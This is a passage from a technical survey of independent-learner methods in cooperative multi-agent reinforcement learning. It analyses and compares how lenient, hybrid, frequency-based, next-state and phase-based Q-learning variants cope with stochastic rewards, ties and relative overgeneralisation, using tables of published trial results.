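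A lenient agent cannot easily correct an initial value that is too high. It rejects almost every reward, so its action values stay tied and it chooses at random while the temperatures fall. By the time it begins to learn, it is no longer lenient, and it averages the rewards it gets with a partner that may still be acting at random. When Wei and Luke varied the initial value in the climbing game, with 1,000 runs per value, the success rate dropped quickly for initial values above about 10, close to the best reward of 11.

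A high $\theta$ makes the delay very long. With $\theta = 10^7$, the agent accepts fewer than 10% of worse outcomes until it has played each action about 3,550 times. With three actions, that takes about 10,600 of the 15,000 rounds that Wei and Luke allowed. Starting the value estimates at the lowest possible reward avoids the problem. Starting them at the first reward the agent receives may not, because a lucky first reward can set them too high.

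In tasks with several steps, the temperatures of early states can fall before later rewards have reached those states. For example, Wei and Luke have a game in which the first step gives no reward and only determines the next state. If the agents act at random, they reach the best next state in one episode out of nine. Without step 5's mixing, the temperature of each first-step action would fall to 2 after about 640 plays. By then, the two actions in the best next state would have had only about 107 plays each, and their temperatures would still be near 29. The agents would therefore start averaging over first-step outcomes before they had learned the value of the best next state.

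Mixing in the next state's temperature slows this cooling. If the next state's temperature stays at 50, the earlier action's temperature cannot fall below about 48, so the agent keeps accepting only 2% of worse outcomes. Without mixing, it would accept 95% of them after 1,000 plays.

The mixing can also cool an earlier state when the next one is colder, which looks undesirable. Wei and Luke tried passing temperature back only when it would heat the earlier state, but in their game with random transitions this cut successful runs from 7,332 to 767 out of 10,000. They found no conclusive reason for the drop, but the rarely visited good state may have kept the first step hot for too long. That would matter because several joint actions in that game have the same best outcome, so agents cannot tell them apart until they start averaging outcomes.

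### When exploration outlasts lenience

Agents can find the best joint action and then abandon it. In one of Wei and Luke's runs of the fully stochastic climbing game without the switch to greedy action selection, both agents valued action a most around round 2,000 but had moved to the joint action (c, c) by about round 2,500. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction and attribute it to exploration that continues after the agents have stopped being lenient.

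This can happen in the original climbing game. If both agents value a, b and c at 11, 7 and 5 and choose by step 2's formula at a temperature of 2, each plays a 84% of the time and b 11%. With $\theta = 0.1$, lenience has practically gone, and the value of a drifts towards its average payoff of 5.9. That is below the 7 recorded for b, so the agent switches to b while its partner is still mostly playing a, and the team usually receives −30.

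The switch to greedy choice removes this exploration. If the agents play their three actions equally often, the switch happens after about 1,930 rounds, shortly before the loss in the run above. Wei and Luke added the switch to prevent numerical overflow in the exponentials, then found that it improved results in nearly all their games. When they varied the minimum temperature, the rate of wrong final policies closely followed the rate of optimal policy destruction, and a minimum of 2 worked well. Decay factors between about 0.996 and 0.998 often worked best. With faster cooling, a has too little time to reach its proper value before lenience ends.

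Greedy agents can still discover (a, a), because only the action they play continues to cool. With $\theta = 10$ and a partner that plays randomly until the switch to greedy play, the row agent in the fully stochastic game values b at about 10.5 and a at about 8.7. It therefore plays b, whose average reward is at most 7 whatever the partner does. As b cools, the agent's estimate of its value drops below 8.7, and the agent tries a, for which it is still lenient.

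This doesn't always work. The agents' temperatures depend on their own choices, so one agent may become greedy while the other is still exploring. An agent may also accept a severe penalty. A single reward of −65 for action a would lower the action's value from 8.7 to 1.3, and a greedy agent may never return to it.

### Ties and the scale of rewards

LMRL2 has no special rule for choosing between equally good joint actions. In the penalty game, lenience first raises the values of both a and c. Eventually one agent happens to play one of them slightly more often, which makes the mismatched action less rewarding for its partner. In a run with $\theta = 10^7$, the values of both actions stayed near 10 until about round 6,500, when one agent settled on a. Its partner followed about 250 rounds later. Wei and Luke also tried six values of $\theta$ from 1 to 100,000, and the agents coordinated in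 all 1,000 runs at each value.

Small rewards make ties harder to break because the probabilities in step 2 depend on how far apart the values are. At a temperature of 2, a lead of 0.1 makes an action only 1.05 times as likely as its rival. Setting $\omega = 0.1$ raises this ratio to 1.65. Wei and Luke needed this setting in a game whose rewards range from 0 to 1. Dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect on action choice as multiplying $\omega$ by ten, so a designer who rescales the rewards should rescale $\omega$ too. The acceptance rule needs no change because it only compares the target with the current value.

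Wei and Luke tried to remove this dependence by basing the probabilities on the rank order of the values. In a game with deceptive rewards, this raised the number of runs that found the right action in every state from 8,407 to 9,983 out of 10,000. But in a game with relative overgeneralisation in both immediate and later rewards, it cut the number from 9,999 to 5,267.

### Switching from the maximum to the average

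In *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, Yehoshua and Amato (2020) replaced the gradual schedule with a single switch. Each agent records the highest reward and the average reward it has received for every state–action pair. For the first 10% to 20% of training, it uses the highest reward in the ordinary Q-learning update in place of the latest one. After that, it uses the average. The pseudocode mistakenly compares the step number with the fraction itself, say 0.1, instead of that fraction of the total steps, so an agent that followed it literally would use averages from the first step.

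The average covers all rewards since training began, including those from the optimistic period. If an agent has played action a 50 times against a random partner, for an average of −6.33, it needs about 167 rewards of 11 before its average for action a exceeds 7. The agents should therefore have settled on action a long before the switch. This may explain why Yehoshua and Amato found that higher exploration rates made the policies unstable when the agents switched.

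In 10,000 trials of 10,000 rounds each, the hybrid agents ended on the best joint action in 100% of trials in the original climbing game, 99.7% in the partially stochastic version and 99.5% in the fully stochastic one. Hysteretic Q-learning reached 100%, 93.9% and 95.0%. The stated exploration rate of 0.01 seems too low to explain the hybrid agents' results. At that rate, two agents that favour other actions would try (a, a) together only once in 90,000 rounds on average, and the optimistic period lasted 1,000 rounds. Reproducing the results will probably require much more exploration early on.

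The trials are also weak evidence that the hybrid rule is better than LMRL2, because LMRL2 scored far lower here in both stochastic games than in Wei and Luke's own tests. Yehoshua and Amato ran shorter trials and used different payoffs in the fully stochastic game. Their list of default settings also gives $\omega$ as 0.1 and swaps the minimum and maximum temperatures, though that may be only a misprint.

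They also tested the rule in tasks with more than one state. In Heaven and Hell, hybrid agents learned the right action in every state in 71.0% of trials, compared with 63.7% for LMRL2 and 56.8% for hysteretic Q-learning. In another task, two agents that could not see each other had to reach a target together on an 8 × 8 grid, and their moves sometimes went astray. The hybrid agents' lead over the others grew as the chance of a stray move rose from 10% to 50%.

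However, the rule is optimistic only about immediate rewards. In Wei and Luke's game where the first step always gives a reward of 0, the highest and average first-step rewards are the same. The hybrid agent therefore averages over the next states from the beginning, as an ordinary Q-learner does, and with a random partner it favours c. Yehoshua and Amato did not test this game.

The optimistic period can also combine a reward with a next state that never follows it. In Heaven and Hell, the agents receive 20 only when both play a, which takes them out of the good state. If a hybrid agent plays a while its partner plays b, they stay in the good state, but the agent's update still uses the 20 it recorded in an earlier round. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value for a approaches 200, although the best possible return is 100. LMRL2 avoids this error because it compares whole targets, in which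 the reward and the next state come from the same step.

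## Separating teammates' mistakes from chance

Lenient and hybrid learners become less optimistic on a schedule, whatever causes their bad outcomes. A learner that knew the causes could ignore the outcomes its teammates spoiled and average over the ones that chance decided. It would value each action at

$$\max_{a_{-i}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u)\;\middle|\; s,a_i,a_{-i}\right],$$

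where the maximum runs over teammates' actions and the average over chance. This ranks action a first in both stochastic climbing games.

An agent cannot tell from rewards alone whether a low reward came from a teammate's mistake or from chance. If an action gives 14 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the partner may be switching between a matching and a mismatched action, or the reward may be random whatever the partner does. To distinguish these cases, the agent can track how often each reward occurs as its teammates learn, or look at which state follows. Agents can also agree beforehand when to change their policies or which joint actions to try.

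### Counting how often the best reward recurs

The frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ), from Kapetanakis and Kudenko, leaves the Q-value as an ordinary average and adds a bonus when the agent chooses its action:

$$E(a) = Q(a) + c\,F(a)\,R_{\max}(a).$$

Here $R_{\max}(a)$ is the best reward that action a has produced, $F(a)$ is the fraction of its plays that produced it, and $c$ is a weight. Against a random partner in the climbing game, with $c = 10$, the row agent's scores for actions a, b and c are 30.3, 17.7 and 18.3. Changing the reward for (b, b) from 7 to either 14 or 0, as in the partially stochastic game, leaves these scores the same, because b's best reward doubles while its frequency halves. Action a has the highest score for the row agent when the weight $c$ is above 4, and for the column agent when it is above 6. There is no upper limit on $c$ in either game, whereas the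 optimism ratio in hysteretic Q-learning has to stay below about 13.7 in the partially stochastic game.

The bonus depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the designer subtracts 20 from every payoff in the partially stochastic game, each action's best reward becomes negative, and getting it often counts against the action. The row agent then ranks b first.

Matignon and colleagues found that FMQ is also sensitive to exploration. It needs a period of nearly random play followed by gradual cooling, and with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 it reached the best joint action in the climbing game only 23% of the time. The problem is the count used to compute $F$. If an agent first receives 11 on its hundredth play of a, $F(a)$ drops to 1/100, and the next 49 plays of a must all earn 11 to bring it back to a third.

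Their modified version, recursive FMQ, sets $F(a)$ to 1 whenever a produces a new best reward. After that, each play of a moves the frequency a small step, with $\alpha_f = 0.05$ in their tests:

$$F(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha_f)F(a)+\alpha_f & \text{if } r = R_{\max}(a)\\ (1-\alpha_f)F(a) & \text{if } r < R_{\max}(a)\end{cases}$$

The score is now a mixture of the best reward and the average:

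$$E(a) = F(a)\,R_{\max}(a) + (1-F(a))\,Q(a).$$

The weight $c$ is gone, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every score. The agents also use the policy rule from distributed Q-learning, so each agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest score.

Suppose both agents have settled on (a, a) and explore with ε = 0.1. The partner plays action a 93.3% of the time, so the row agent's $F(a)$ settles around 0.933 and its average reward for a settles around 9.27. The score for a is then 0.933 × 11 + 0.067 × 9.27 = 10.88. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

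| Row agent's action | Partner | Best reward | F | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Settled on a | 11 | 0.93 | 9.27 | **10.88** |
| b | Settled on b | 7 | 0.93 | 5.73 | 6.92 |
| b, if (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | Settled on b | 14 | 0.47 | 5.73 | 9.59 |
| a | Random | 11 | 0.33 | −6.33 | −0.56 |
| c | Random | 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | **2.78** |

In the third row, the mixture brings b down from its best reward of 14 to 9.59, below a. In these games only one joint action produces each action's best reward, so the frequency is a product of two probabilities:

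$$F(a_i) \approx \Pr(\text{teammates play their part}) \times \Pr(\text{best reward} \mid \text{that joint action}).$$

The first rises towards 1 as the teammates settle on their actions. The second is fixed by the game at 1 for (a, a) and 0.5 for the noisy (b, b).

With a random partner, though, c still scores highest. The reset brings the agents to a. The first time they play (a, a), both set $F(a)$ to 1, value a at 11 and switch to it together. After that, each agent's steady play of a keeps the other's $F(a)$ high. A first reward of 14 draws both agents to b in the same way, but b's score falls below 10.88 after roughly two dozen rounds of (b, b). They may not return to a in the same round, and whoever switches first receives −30. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, recursive FMQ still solved the partially stochastic game every time, but it solved the fully stochastic one in only about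 a third of trials. In the fully stochastic game, the best reward for (a, a) also comes only half of the time. Settled agents score a at 10.5, and a single reward of −65 lowers that to 6.3, well below b.

The reset also makes the agent slow to recover from a lucky reward. In the earlier choice between a safe 10 and a risky action that yields 100 once in a hundred tries, one success raises the risky action's score to 100. The agent then needs 46 failures in a row before it prefers the safe action again, compared with nine for a hysteretic learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The error is temporary, though, because the risky action's score is only about 2 in the long run.

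Such frequencies are meaningful only when the best reward can recur exactly. With continuous noise it never does, so $F$ decays towards zero and the agent ends up averaging rewards. A practical version would have to count rewards that fall within a tolerance of the best one that the designer chooses.

In their 2012 survey, Matignon and colleagues extended the idea to games with several states and called the result SOoN, for "Swing between Optimistic or Neutral". Each agent keeps an optimistic value, updated as in distributed Q-learning, alongside an ordinary Q-value, and mixes the two according to a frequency. A frequency based only on the current step would be misleading. If an action always leads to the same state, where the noisy (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, the optimistic target for that action never varies, so its frequency stays at 1 even though its optimistic value is twice the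 true average. SOoN therefore uses a frequency that also takes later states into account.

### Predicting what good teammates would bring about

In tasks with several states, the next state often reveals what the teammates did. If two robots carry a table and it tips to the left, each robot can tell something about the other's move without observing it. Ideal independent Q-learning (I2Q) builds on this. Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q*, first define the best reply that teammates could make to an agent's action, $\pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i) = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, where $Q$ is the optimal joint value. They call the resulting chances of each next state the ideal transition probabilities. An agent that could sample from these would learn

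$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\,a_i,\,\pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i))}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_u Q_i(s',u)\right].$$

The I2Q paper proves that the value an agent learns under the ideal transition probabilities equals the maximum of $Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ over the teammates' actions. If the task has only one optimal joint policy, each agent's best action is its part of that policy. The proof allows random transitions, because the formula still averages over them. But the agent doesn't know the ideal probabilities and has to estimate them, and I2Q assumes a deterministic environment to do so.

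Each agent learns a value for moving from one state to another, whichever joint action causes the move:

$$Q^{ss}_i(s,s') = r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q^{ss}_i(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ ranges over the states that can follow $s'$. No action appears in this formula, so changes in the teammates' policies do not disturb it, and every agent converges to the same values. Among the states that can follow $s$ when the agent plays $a_i$, the one with the highest $Q^{ss}_i$ is the one that ideal teammates would bring about. The agent uses that state in place of the observed one when it updates $Q_i(s,a_i)$.

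With large or continuous state spaces, the agent cannot list the possible next states, so it trains a network $f_i(s,a_i)$ to predict the best one. Training maximises $\lambda Q^{ss}_i(s,f_i) - (f_i - s')^2$, which favours predicted states that have high value and are close to the states that actually followed. With a large $\lambda$, the network may predict states that cannot occur.

I2Q also requires the reward to depend only on the current and next states. The climbing game as usually played has one state, so I2Q could not use the next state to distinguish joint actions. In Jiang and Lu's matrix games, each joint action leads to its own state. They generated 100 such games for each length from three to six stages, with two agents, three actions each and rewards between −1 and 1, and trained four times on each game. When half of all moves were exploratory, ordinary independent Q-learners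 failed to converge to the optimal policies and their results varied widely. I2Q did better at every length.

In a random environment, $Q^{ss}_i$ becomes the value of the best possible transition, lucky ones included. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error in $Q_i$. If the predicted next state really follows with probability at least $p$ when the teammates reply ideally, the error is at most

$$\frac{\Delta r}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p},$$

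where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 9.1 times $\Delta r$ for $p = 0.5$ and still 5.3 times for $p = 0.9$, when no two returns can differ by more than ten times $\Delta r$. Only near $p = 0.99$, where it falls to 0.9 times, does it say much. I2Q may do better in practice, because the penalty on distance keeps its predictions close to common next states, but the guarantee is really one for nearly deterministic tasks.

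### Taking the maximum over averages

Best Possible Q-learning was designed for random environments. The survey by Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update as

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde P_i(\cdot\mid s,a_i)}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_u Q_i(s',u)\right]\right\}.$$

Each $\tilde P_i$ is the set of transition probabilities that the agent would face under one randomly chosen policy of its teammates. The agent averages over random outcomes under that policy and keeps the best average it has found. In a deterministic environment, this becomes distributed Q-learning. Convergence to the optimal joint policy requires the agent to sample every possible $\tilde P_i$. Jiang and Lu (2025), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, also assume that only one joint policy is optimal.

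The hard part is estimating the average. In the partially stochastic climbing game, suppose the row agent and its partner both play b for ten rounds. The ten rewards average more than 11 if at least eight of them are 14, which happens 5.5% of the time. Since the agent never lowers a value, 50 ten-round batches lead it to overrate b in 94% of runs. With 100 rounds per batch, the chance that a batch averages more than 11 falls below one in 100 million. The agent therefore needs long stretches of data from each teammate policy, but it can't tell when the policy changes.

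According to Jiang and colleagues, the neural-network version avoids the bookkeeping by storing all experience in a single buffer and relying on the teammates' changing behaviour to supply different transition probabilities. This requires less data, but a sample from the buffer mixes several teammate policies, so it no longer meets the theorem's condition.

MaxMax Q-learning goes back to next states and replaces I2Q's single prediction with a set of candidates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the target

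$$y = \max_{\hat s'\in\hat{\mathcal S}}\left[R_i(s,\hat s') + \gamma\max_u Q_i(\hat s',u)\right].$$

The set $\hat{\mathcal S}$ contains the observed next state and, in most of the experiments, 15 random samples. Each agent learns the 5% and 95% quantiles of every coordinate of the next state and draws the samples from between them. The agent also has to learn the reward function $R_i$, because it has no observed rewards for the sampled states.

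The convergence analysis assumes that the environment is deterministic, that rewards and optimal values are smooth, and that every candidate next state can occur. If the best candidate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true best next state, the error in the Q-values is at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for some constant $K$. For a state with one coordinate, the closest of 15 samples from an interval is on average within a sixteenth of the interval's width of the best point in it. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

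Sampling each coordinate separately can break the last assumption. If a teammate always ends up at −1 or 1, sampling from the interval between them can produce 0, a position that never occurs, and a high predicted reward there would inflate the target. The quantiles can also leave out the best state when teammates produce it less than 5% of the time. The agent then uses that state only in updates where it was the observed next state.

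Zhu and colleagues compared the method with hysteretic and ordinary independent learners and with two versions of I2Q, all adapted to continuous actions. One I2Q version kept the original schedule, which trains every network several times per round. The other repeated the training only for the Q-network. The table gives mean returns over eight runs.

| Task | MaxMax | Hysteretic | I2Q, original schedule | I2Q, second version | Ordinary |
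|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents seek a narrow central zone | **19.55** | 19.47 | 17.84 | 14.62 | 14.67 |
| Five agents seek the zone | **20.44** | 16.02 | 16.91 | 2.98 | 13.94 |
| Reach a target together, penalty 0.2 for going alone | **−15.66** | −19.12 | −51.24 | −33.16 | −30.91 |
| The same, penalty 0.5 | **−18.01** | −50.12 | −60.55 | −60.54 | −60.25 |
| Two agents control a running robot | **−134.09** | −152.66 | −135.65 | −140.94 | −163.81 |

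Hysteretic learning does nearly as well as MaxMax in the easiest task, with much less computation. MaxMax's extra models are more worthwhile when the penalty for acting alone rises or the team grows. On the running robot, the original I2Q scores about the same as MaxMax, whose 95% confidence interval is ±16 points. I2Q did poorly in the target task partly because its Q-values rose rapidly and wrongly in some runs, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors in $Q^{ss}$. They report that MaxMax also stayed ahead in a version of the central-zone task with random transitions and rewards, even though its target takes the maximum over next states that include those reached by luck.

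### Ties between joint policies

I2Q and Best Possible Q-learning would assign a and c equal values in the penalty game, so agents could still choose mismatched actions. The theorem for MaxMax Q-learning only bounds the error in the values, so it does not rule out mismatched actions either.

For I2Q, Jiang and Lu suggest making exact ties very unlikely by adding a small random bonus $\hat r(s,s')$ to the reward, fixed before training and the same for all agents. If the bonus is at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the loss the designer will accept, the agents lose no more than the accepted loss by following it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the bonus can be at most 0.01 per step. The agents then have to estimate values with errors smaller than the bonus, which is hard for a neural network.

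The bonus also fails when two tied joint actions lead to the same next state. Suppose two robots can get a box through a door if both push from the left or both push from the right. Either way, the box ends up in the same place and the robots get the same bonus, so the two actions are still tied for each robot.

### Holding policies fixed

If teammates kept their policies fixed for long enough, all the remaining variation would come from chance, and ordinary averages would be right. In MA2QL, one of the methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, agents take turns learning while the others keep their policies fixed. This converges to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In the climbing game, the agents can get stuck at (b, b), as Claus and Boutilier's agents did.

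*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* divides training into long phases. All agents hold their policies fixed during a phase, then change them at the same time when it ends. Each agent observes the full state, its own actions and its own rewards.

1. Every agent follows a fixed policy, apart from a small amount of random exploration, and runs ordinary Q-learning from fresh values.
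2. At the end, it adds up its policy's estimated value over all states to get a score, and works out which policies would be best replies to its teammates.
3. It compares the score with its best score from a limited number of recent phases, allowing some tolerance.
4. If the score is good enough, it usually keeps its policy or moves to a best reply, and tries a random policy with a small probability. If the score is too low, it tries random policies more often.

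The agent averages within each phase and looks for the maximum between phases. The limited memory in step 3 matters because a lucky estimate could otherwise set a standard that no policy can meet, just as a lucky reward permanently misleads a distributed Q-learner.

The paper proves that, in the long run, the team plays an optimal joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired, even with random transitions. This requires that phases and memory be long enough, that satisfied agents experiment rarely enough, and that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. The result holds even when several joint policies are optimal, because a mismatched pair of policies earns a low score and the agents try others. If the designer knows a score that separates optimal policies from all others, agents can use it as a fixed standard, and the team then settles on an optimal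 joint policy with probability 1. If the standard is too low, the agents may settle on a suboptimal joint policy.

In the simulation, two agents, each with two actions, moved between a low-cost and a high-cost state. Transitions led to the expected state 95% of the time, and phases lasted 5,000 to 10,000 steps. When satisfied agents had a 0.001 probability of experimenting, the joint policy was optimal more than 90% of the time.

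This method is slow because the agents search over whole policies. In this simulation, each agent has four policies, so there are 16 joint policies. If the agents drew joint policies at random, they would need 16 phases on average to find the best one, or 80,000 steps at 5,000 steps per phase. With ten states and three actions, two agents would have 59,049 policies each and about 3.5 billion joint policies. Best replies can shorten the search, but in games like the climbing game they may lead the team to a worse equilibrium, which it can leave only through random experiments.

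### Agreeing on joint actions beforehand

Agents that are allowed to agree on a procedure before training can avoid the ambiguity altogether. Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, analyse three settings in which each agent observes the current state and its own action but cannot communicate during learning. The settings differ in what else the agents observe.

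| Teammates' actions | Reward each agent observes | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The same reward as everyone else | $\sqrt{H^4 S A T}$ |
| Visible | Its own random draw | $\sqrt{H^4 S A T}$ |
| Hidden | Its own random draw | $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with the best joint policy. $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of joint actions and $T$ the total number of steps. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

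The first setting is the same as for the independent learners discussed so far, except for the agreement. Each agent keeps a table over all joint actions and runs the same deterministic algorithm, which explores by adding a bonus to rarely tried joint actions and breaks ties by an agreed order. Since all agents start with the same table and receive the same rewards and states, their tables stay identical, and each agent knows the others' actions without seeing them. In the partially stochastic climbing game, both agents would record every reward of 14 and 0 under (b, b) and average them correctly.

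This matches the bound for a central controller that runs the same algorithm, and it has the same problem of size. It also depends on every agent following the procedure exactly. If one agent makes a random move, the others credit the result to the wrong joint action.

Xu and colleagues estimate that two agents with three actions each, ten states and 20 steps per episode would lose less than 0.1 per episode on average after about 100,000 episodes. This estimate does not follow from their bound, which guarantees that average only after about 29 billion episodes, even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors. The bound covers the worst case, so actual learning may be far quicker.

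When agents can see each other's actions but receive different rewards, an agent that finds a joint action inferior deliberately switches away from it, and the others see this and drop that joint action too. When actions are hidden and rewards are separate, agents cannot use this signal, so they try all joint actions in an agreed order for a fixed number of episodes and then commit to the one with the highest estimate. Xu and colleagues argue that after enough exploration all the agents' value tables will favour the same joint action. This argument fails when two joint actions are exactly equal in value. In the penalty game with noisy rewards, one agent may estimate (a, a) at 10.01 and (c, c) at 9.99 while its partner has the estimates reversed. The agreed order cannot break the tie because neither agent sees one, and with independent noise they commit to mismatched actions in about half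 of all runs.

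## Choosing among the rules: results of comparative trials

Two studies have compared most of these rules on tasks small enough to store the values in a table. In 2012, Matignon and colleagues tested five methods on one-state games, Boutilier's game, two pursuit tasks and the surface with 270 actuators. In 2016, Wei and Luke tested seven methods on twelve two-agent games, running each method 10,000 times on each game. They tuned every method separately for each game, partly by hand and partly with an automated search.

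Both studies included WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill-climbing), which comes from research on competitive games. It updates its values as ordinary Q-learning does but separately stores a probability for each action. It shifts these probabilities towards the highest-valued action, slowly when the current policy is doing better than the agent's average past policy and quickly when it is doing worse.

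### The climbing games

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended on the best joint action. A dash means the study did not test that combination.

| Method | Deterministic, 2012 | Deterministic, 2016 | Partially stochastic, 2012 | Partially stochastic, 2016 | Fully stochastic, 2012 | Fully stochastic, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 | 17 | – | 18 | – | 18 |
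| Distributed | 100 | 100 | 7 | 28 | – | 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 75 | 0 | 26 |
| Recursive FMQ (2012), SOoN (2016) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 87 |
| Original FMQ | – | 100 | – | 99 | – | 39 |
| Lenient (LMRL2) | – | 100 | – | 99 | – | 90 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | 4 | – | 4 | – | 7 |

Every optimistic method solves the deterministic game, while ordinary Q-learning fails in all three games. The optimistic methods differ in performance only when payoffs are random, where the two that adjust their optimism, SOoN and LMRL2, do far better than the two that keep it fixed. Chance cannot explain the gaps between the two years' results, because a success rate of 82% over 500 trials is uncertain by about three percentage points, and a rate of 75% over 10,000 runs by less than one.

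### Boutilier's game and the size of the penalty

In Boutilier's game, Matignon and colleagues rewarded the agents with 10 for picking the same action on the risky route and 7 for taking the safe route. A mismatch gave either 0 or −100. In the stochastic version, the safe route gave 14 or 0 with equal chance. The table gives the percentage of 200 trials in which the agents learned to take the risky route and pick the same action.

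| Method | Mismatch 0, safe reward fixed | Mismatch −100, safe reward fixed | Mismatch 0, safe reward random | Mismatch −100, safe reward random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 6 | 100 | 12 |
| Distributed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| WoLF-PHC | 100 | 8 | 100 | 14 |

With a penalty of −100, the risky route is better only if the agents match more than 97.3% of the time. Each agent explored on 5% of its moves, and half of those random moves landed on its usual action, so once the pair had settled, an agent playing its usual action matched its partner 97.5% of the time. At that rate, the risky route averages 7.25, barely more than the 7 from the safe route. A single mismatch lowers an ordinary learner's value for the matching action from 10 to −1, and the learner switches to the safe route. For a hysteretic learner with a decrease rate of 0.01, the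 same mismatch lowers the value only to 8.9.

The random safe reward weakens this protection. Matignon and colleagues reduced the optimism ratio from 10 to 2 for the stochastic version, but even at 2 the safe route's value settles at 9.3 and the risky route's at 8.6. The risky route keeps the higher value only when the ratio is below about 1.26, which is close to ordinary Q-learning, so a better ratio would probably not have made the method succeed here.

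Wei and Luke found that every method solved Boutilier's game in at least 99.9% of runs. With their penalty of −10, the agents needed to match only 75% of the time. The two results are compatible, but a reader of only the later one would conclude that the game needs no optimism.

### Random transitions and misleading rewards

The next table gives Wei and Luke's results for all their games with more than one state. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the agents acted optimally from the starting state.

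| Game | Main difficulty | Lenient | SOoN | Ordinary | Hysteretic | Distributed | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutilier, penalty −10 | Ties | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Heaven and Hell | Deception | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient 1 | Deception | 100 | 100 | 87 | 99 | 100 | 23 |
| Gradient 2 | Deception, random rewards | 100 | 68 | 60 | 56 | 13 | 59 |
| RO 1 | Overgeneralisation from later rewards | 100 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
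| RO 2 | Overgeneralisation from immediate and later rewards | 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 5 |
| RO 3 | Overgeneralisation, random transitions | 73 | 52 | 53 | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Common Interest | Ties, random transitions | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 21 | 100 |

In the two Gradient games, the team must twice accept the lowest immediate reward to reach a state that pays 30. The 93% for distributed Q-learning in RO 2 is odd, because that game is deterministic and the algorithm should always solve it with enough exploration. Wei and Luke do not explain this result.

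RO 3, the earlier example with random transitions, is the clearest case against optimism. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 53% of runs and hysteretic Q-learning in 27%. The hysteretic agents used a decrease rate of 0.0001, for an optimism ratio of 1,000. The joint actions (a, a) and (c, c) reach the good state 50% and 40% of the time. Ignoring discounting, average backups give them values of 5 and 4, but hysteretic updates at that ratio give 9.990 and 9.985, so the agents can hardly tell them apart.

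Tuning explains part of that gap. Since hysteretic Q-learning with equal learning rates is ordinary Q-learning, a thorough search should have found hysteretic settings that roughly matched or beat the ordinary learner's 53%. The trial is good evidence against a ratio of 1,000 between the two rates in a game with random transitions, but it provides little evidence about a ratio of 2.

Lenient learning leads in RO 3 and Gradient 2, but its lead in Gradient 2 depends on how success is measured. Wei and Luke also counted "complete" policies, which choose correctly in every state, including states that the team would never visit if it played well. By that measure, LMRL2 scored 5.5% instead of 99.97%, and WoLF-PHC came first with 51%. A team that always starts from the same state and rarely strays can ignore the difference, but a team that may start anywhere, or that disturbances may push off course,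 needs a complete policy.

### Teams of two to five

Matignon and colleagues also varied the number of agents in their larger penalty game. The team receives 10 if at least half of the agents play a and the rest play c, and −100 if fewer than half play a and the rest play c. If at least half play b and the rest play c, the team receives 2 in the deterministic version, and either 12 or 6 with equal probability in the stochastic version. Any other combination of actions gives a reward of 0. In the deterministic version, every method succeeded in at least 91% of trials at every team size. The table gives the percentages for the stochastic version.

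| Agents | Rounds per trial | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 92 | 0 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 10 | 0 | 56 | 94 | 1 |

The two-agent game is easier than the usual penalty game because an agent that plays action a never receives the penalty. When the other agents act at random, action a averages 6.67 in the two-agent game and −7.8 in the three-agent game.

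The stochastic version adds noise and raises the average reward for b from 2 to 9, so a team that settles on b loses only 1 per round instead of 8. It also makes b harder for a hysteretic learner to reject. Matignon and colleagues used an optimism ratio of 2 for two and three agents, so a learner whose team has settled on b values it at exactly 10, the same as a. For four and five agents they used a ratio of 10, which raises that value to 11.5. The ratio can't fully explain the failures, since ordinary learners value b correctly at 9 and failed even more often. Matignon and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of setting the exploration schedule and the decrease rate together, because an agent has to be more optimistic the more its teammates explore.

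Recursive FMQ performed best, but its parameters varied with the number of agents. The frequency learning rate was 0.01 with two agents and 0.0001 with five, and the chance that at least one agent explored was 10% with two agents and 20% with five.

### Pursuit and the actuator surface

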